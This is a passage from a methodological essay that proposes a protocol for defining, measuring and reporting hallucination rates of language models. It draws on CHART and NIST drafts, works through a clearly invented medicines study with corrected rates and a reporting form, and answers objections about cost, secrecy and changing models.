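Health researchers have gone furthest in setting standards for reporting. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist called CHART. The team had reviewed 137 studies of health advice from chatbots and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts. A survey of 531 people and a panel of 48 then helped choose the checklist's 12 items and 39 subitems. Under CHART, authors should report the exact version of the model,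 the prompts, all the responses, the reference standard, and whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were assessing.

CHART makes a study easier to repeat, but it doesn't determine the rate. Its flow diagram divides responses only into valid ones and missing or invalid ones, so two teams could classify refusals differently. Allaf and Ozcan followed CHART in their orthodontic study and still had two overall rates, depending on how they treated failed citation lookups. TRIPOD-LLM, another reporting statement from 2025, also covers health studies that develop or fine-tune a language model, but it too is a reporting checklist rather than a measurement method.

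Government bodies have worked on benchmarks in general. In January 2026, NIST requested comments on AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide, in a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Nine countries and the European Union then built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, checking judge models against people on a representative sample, numbering each version of a test and reporting uncertainty. It also suggests using prediction-powered inference to make judges more reliable.

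These recommendations would remove many of the faults in published hallucination rates, but they are mainly for tests of capability. The network excludes tests of propensity, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A hallucination rate reflects both capability and propensity, because it depends on what a model knows and how readily it guesses. The network allows evaluators to adjust prompts to bring out a model's best performance, for example by reducing refusals, but this can also make the model guess more. Kalai and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini showed how much more a model can hallucinate when the prompt tells it to guess.

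Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy across a wider population of similar questions. The two need different calculations. NIST tested its statistical approach, which also estimates how difficult each question is, on 22 models and three benchmarks. Work toward an international standard is still at an early stage. In 2025 NIST sought comments on an outline for a general standard on AI testing.

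### The parts of the protocol

The protocol below combines these proposals with the practices from medicine. In the last column, "published" marks a rule others have proposed for AI, "adapted" a rule from another field, and "new" a rule that comes from none of the works named.

| Part | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | Write down what to include and exclude before the test, and number the version | Adapted from epidemiology; Valjakka and colleagues propose naming the standard |
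| Certainty | Grade cases as suspected, probable or confirmed, and list indeterminate results separately | Adapted from CDC and the Brighton Collaboration |
| Severity | Record whether each case is major or minor, whatever its certainty | Published: Asgari and colleagues |
| Unit of count | Count responses, and report the rate per claim beside it | New |
| Flow table | Put every prompt in exactly one row | Adapted from STARD |
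| Denominators | Publish all three rates and the number of correct answers | New as a requirement; each rate is already in use |
| Grader | Measure the judge's errors on each model's own answers | Published: Fiedler |
| Interval | Include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates | Published: Lee and colleagues |

The case definition first states whether the rate measures faithfulness or factual correctness, then lists criteria that a grader can apply without guessing what the publisher meant. The International Network recommends version numbers such as 1.0.0, in which the first digit changes after a significant redesign and the last after a bug fix. For a hallucination rate, any edit that could turn a case into a non-case should change the first digit, even if it alters only one word. The publisher should then grade the stored answers under both versions.

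Evaluators should also deposit the definition publicly before they send the first prompt. Allaf and Ozcan deposited their protocol one day after their study began, so they describe the study as pre-specified but not preregistered.

Under the protocol, a hedged error is not a hallucination, because the model did not state it as fact, but the publisher reports the number of hedged errors separately. In the orthodontic study, a made-up treatment protocol counted as an error only if the response contained no hedging, so the result that hedged answers almost never had a clinical error followed largely from the definition. Allaf and Ozcan advise separating what a response claims from how confidently it claims it.

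The protocol classifies cases by certainty. A response is a suspected case if a judge model flags it. It becomes a probable case if a person completes a search and finds no trace of something that should be easy to find, such as a cited paper, and a confirmed case if reliable evidence contradicts the claim. If the search can't be completed or good sources conflict, the result is indeterminate. The headline rate includes confirmed and probable cases, even those the judge missed.

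Whoever assigns a severity tier should read the response rather than rely on the type of error alone. Allaf and Ozcan call for clinicians to rate individual responses without knowing which model wrote them. Two tiers, major and minor, are enough to begin with.

The response is the main unit because everyone can count responses the same way, whereas one person may divide a paragraph into five claims and another may divide it into eight. The rate per claim is still useful for comparing models that write at different lengths.

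Every model should get the same prompts under the same conditions. A publisher could also test a product in its own setup, for example with web search on, but should list that result separately. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* makes a similar distinction for tests of AI agents: a standardised setup is usually enough to compare models, but finding the limits of what AI can do requires the leading products, each with its own setup.

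Evaluators need to check the judge on each model because a good result elsewhere may not carry over. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues tested six sets of hallucination metrics on 37 models and found that the metrics often failed to match human judgement. Evaluators should also adjust the judge's prompt on one set of answers and measure its errors on another.

### An invented study

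Suppose a company wants to know how often a model gives false information about medicines. It draws 1,000 questions at random from a large pool and asks the model each one once, without web search. The model refuses 60 questions under a safety rule, abstains on 140 and answers 800. A judge model flags 120 of the 800 answers, or 15%.

To measure the judge's errors, the company asks the same model another 400 questions from the pool and gets 320 answers. Two pharmacists label all of these without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third settles their disagreements. They find 40 hallucinations. The judge flagged 34 of those, so its sensitivity is 0.85. It passed 266 of the other 280 answers, so its specificity is 0.95.

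The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the share of the 800 answers that are hallucinations:

(0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5%

That is 100 answers. The judge would have caught 85 of them and missed 15, and its other 35 flags would be false alarms.

The pharmacists judged 256 of the 280 sound answers fully correct and 24 partly correct, meaning incomplete, too imprecise, or wrong only in a claim that the model hedged. If the 700 sound answers in the main test split the same way, 640 were fully correct and 60 partly correct.

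| Outcome | Responses | How the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Refused under a content rule | 60 | Counted |
| Abstained | 140 | Counted |
| No response for technical reasons | 0 | Counted |
| Hallucinated | 100 | Estimated |
| Partly correct | 60 | Estimated |
| Correct | 640 | Estimated |
| Total | 1,000 | |

The three rates follow from this table:

- Share of all prompts: 100 / 1,000 = 10.0%
- Share of answers: 100 / 800 = 12.5%
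- Share of responses that were not fully correct: 100 / (1,000 − 640) = 27.8%

A reader who prefers to leave out the refusals can do so. The first rate would become 10.6% and the last 33.3%.

For the share of answers, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. PPI++ gives the same estimate with a margin of about 2.8 points, so the company reports the PPI++ interval of 9.7% to 15.3%.

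If the company tested a second model in the same way and found a similar rate, the difference between the two rates, as a share of all prompts, would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A one-point gap would be weak evidence for ranking one model above the other. Both intervals assume that the pharmacists' final labels are right, and both apply to questions like those in the pool, which may not resemble what patients ask.

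Of the 40 hallucinations in the labelled sample, 32 are confirmed and 8 probable, while 10 are major and 30 minor. Major hallucinations occur in about 3.1% of answers, with an interval of 1.7% to 5.7%. That interval is wide relative to the estimate, so a company concerned mainly with dangerous errors would need to label more answers.

The pharmacists reached a decision on every answer in this example. If they had been unable to decide on 8 of the 280 answers they passed, the company would report both 12.5%, which counts those 8 as non-cases, and 15.0%, which counts them as cases.

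### A reporting form

The form below records everything a reader needs to decide whether two rates are comparable. The right-hand column contains the results of the invented study. The criteria use US epidemiology notation, in which N marks a necessary criterion and O marks a group of criteria of which at least one must be met.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model name and exact version; tested November 2–4, 2026 |
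| Settings | No web search; default reasoning effort; no second model for refused questions |
| Prompts | 1,000 questions on medicines, drawn at random from a pool; one wording, one attempt, a new chat for each |
| Instructions about uncertainty | "Say so if you do not know"; no penalty stated |
| Case definition | Medicines 1.0.0; factual correctness; deposited October 20, 2026 |
| Include | Response states the claim as fact (N); claim is specific enough to check (N); official product information contradicts it (O), or it cites a work that a completed search did not find (O) |
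| Exclude | True details missing from the reference answer; hedged claims; failed lookups |
| Unit of count | One response |
| Flow | 1,000 prompts: 60 refused, 140 abstained, 0 failed, 800 answered |
| Answers (estimated) | 640 correct, 60 partly correct, 100 hallucinated |
| Rate, all prompts | 10.0% (7.7% to 12.3%) |
| Rate, answers | 12.5% (9.7% to 15.3%) |
| Rate, not fully correct | 27.8% (22% to 33%) |
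| Judge's uncorrected rate | 15.0% of answers |
| Judge and its errors | Judge's name, version and prompt; flagged 34 of 40 hallucinations and passed 266 of 280 other answers by this model |
| Human labels | Two pharmacists, working independently: both flagged 35, only the first 6, only the second 5, neither 274 |
| Certainty (sample of 320) | 32 confirmed, 8 probable, 0 indeterminate |
| Severity (sample of 320) | 10 major, 30 minor |
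| Hedged errors (sample of 320) | 6 answers |
| Rate per claim (sample of 320) | 48 of 1,600 claims (3.0%) |
| Changes since last version | None; first version |
| Available to outsiders | Definition, judge prompt, and the labelled sample with its questions |

A reader can compare two forms line by line. If the case definition, prompts, settings and unit match, the rates are comparable even if the publishers used different judges, as long as each corrected for its judge's errors. If only the prompts differ, that difference may explain a gap between the rates. If the definitions differ, someone has to regrade one set of answers using the other definition.

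A reader who thinks hedged errors should count as hallucinations can add the 6 answers in the entry for hedged errors to the 40 hallucinations in the sample, which raises the rate from 12.5% to 14.4% of answers.

### Objections

One definition can't suit every use of AI. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a notice about another draft guide, NIST acknowledges that requirements and methods can vary significantly between fields. In *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the standards body ANSI presents that guide as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

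This is a good argument against a single definition, but the protocol doesn't require one. A hospital that summarises records would choose faithfulness, the medicines study used factual correctness, and both definitions can be recorded on the same form. The objection is still partly right, because if every organisation wrote its own definition, the forms would explain why rates differ without making them comparable. A few shared definitions would help most, perhaps one each for summaries, factual answers and citations. An organisation that needs its own definition could grade answers under both that and the nearest shared one.

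A fixed standard also gives developers a fixed target. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the same NIST draft discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the developer of the invented model trains it to abstain more, and it now abstains on 200 questions it used to answer, 150 of them correctly and 50 with hallucinations. All three hallucination rates fall, to 5.0% of prompts, 8.3% of answers and 9.8% of responses that were not fully correct. The loss to users shows only in the number of correct answers, which drops from 640 to 490.

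This is why the form includes the correct answers as well as the three rates. The entry for hedged errors would likewise show when a model adds "I may be mistaken" to everything. The form cannot show whether a developer trained a model on the test questions, so publishers would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

Expert labels are expensive. Norman and colleagues put specialist consulting at several hundred dollars an hour. If the two pharmacists each spend five minutes on each of the 320 answers, they work about 53 hours in total. At $300 an hour, labeling costs $16,000 for one model and $160,000 for a leaderboard of ten.

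Norman and colleagues reply that such costs are tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that many groups can reuse expert knowledge for years. The questions and reference answers can be reused this way, but the protocol's labels are less reusable because experts have to label each new model's answers. The comparison with training costs also doesn't help a university group that has no training budget.

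Labelling 160 answers instead of 320 halves the cost but raises the margin of error for the share of answers from about 2.8 to 3.8 points. Trained non-specialists can check whether a cited paper exists, so experts need to check only the medical claims. A group that cannot afford any labels can still publish the flow table and the definition, and present the judge's flags as suspected cases.

Secrecy creates a different problem, because outsiders can't check a test they can't see. In July 2026 NIST launched an evaluation programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will grade models on blind test data, which they won't have seen in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Norman and colleagues want publishers to release the questions instead.

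Because the protocol uses separate questions for the main test and for checking the judge, the company can keep the 1,000 test questions private and publish the other 400 with the model's responses and the pharmacists' labels. Outsiders can then examine the definition in use and grade the answers themselves. They can also see whether the judge flagged similar shares of the two sets, as it did here (15% of each). A large difference would suggest that the published questions are not typical. Outsiders would still have to trust the company, or an independent auditor, about the private questions. Because later models may train on the published questions, the company needs new ones for its next check.

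Finally, models change faster than standards, so the models that led a committee to write a rule may be out of use by the time it agrees on one. Huo and colleagues searched the literature in October 2023 to develop the CHART checklist, which they published in August 2025. Allaf and Ozcan limit their results to particular versions of five models during eight days in 2026.

But a case definition need not change with each new model, because it describes outputs, and a false dose is false whichever model wrote it. The questions do go out of date, since they may become too easy. So does the measurement of the judge's errors, but the protocol repeats that for every model. The definition may still need occasional revision, and CHART offers an example of how to manage this. Its developers arranged to review developments every six months until 2026 and can update single items without reopening the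 whole list, although a change needs the agreement of 90% of a standing panel. A standard for hallucination rates could work in the same way, as long as each revision has a number and readers can see which one a publisher used.
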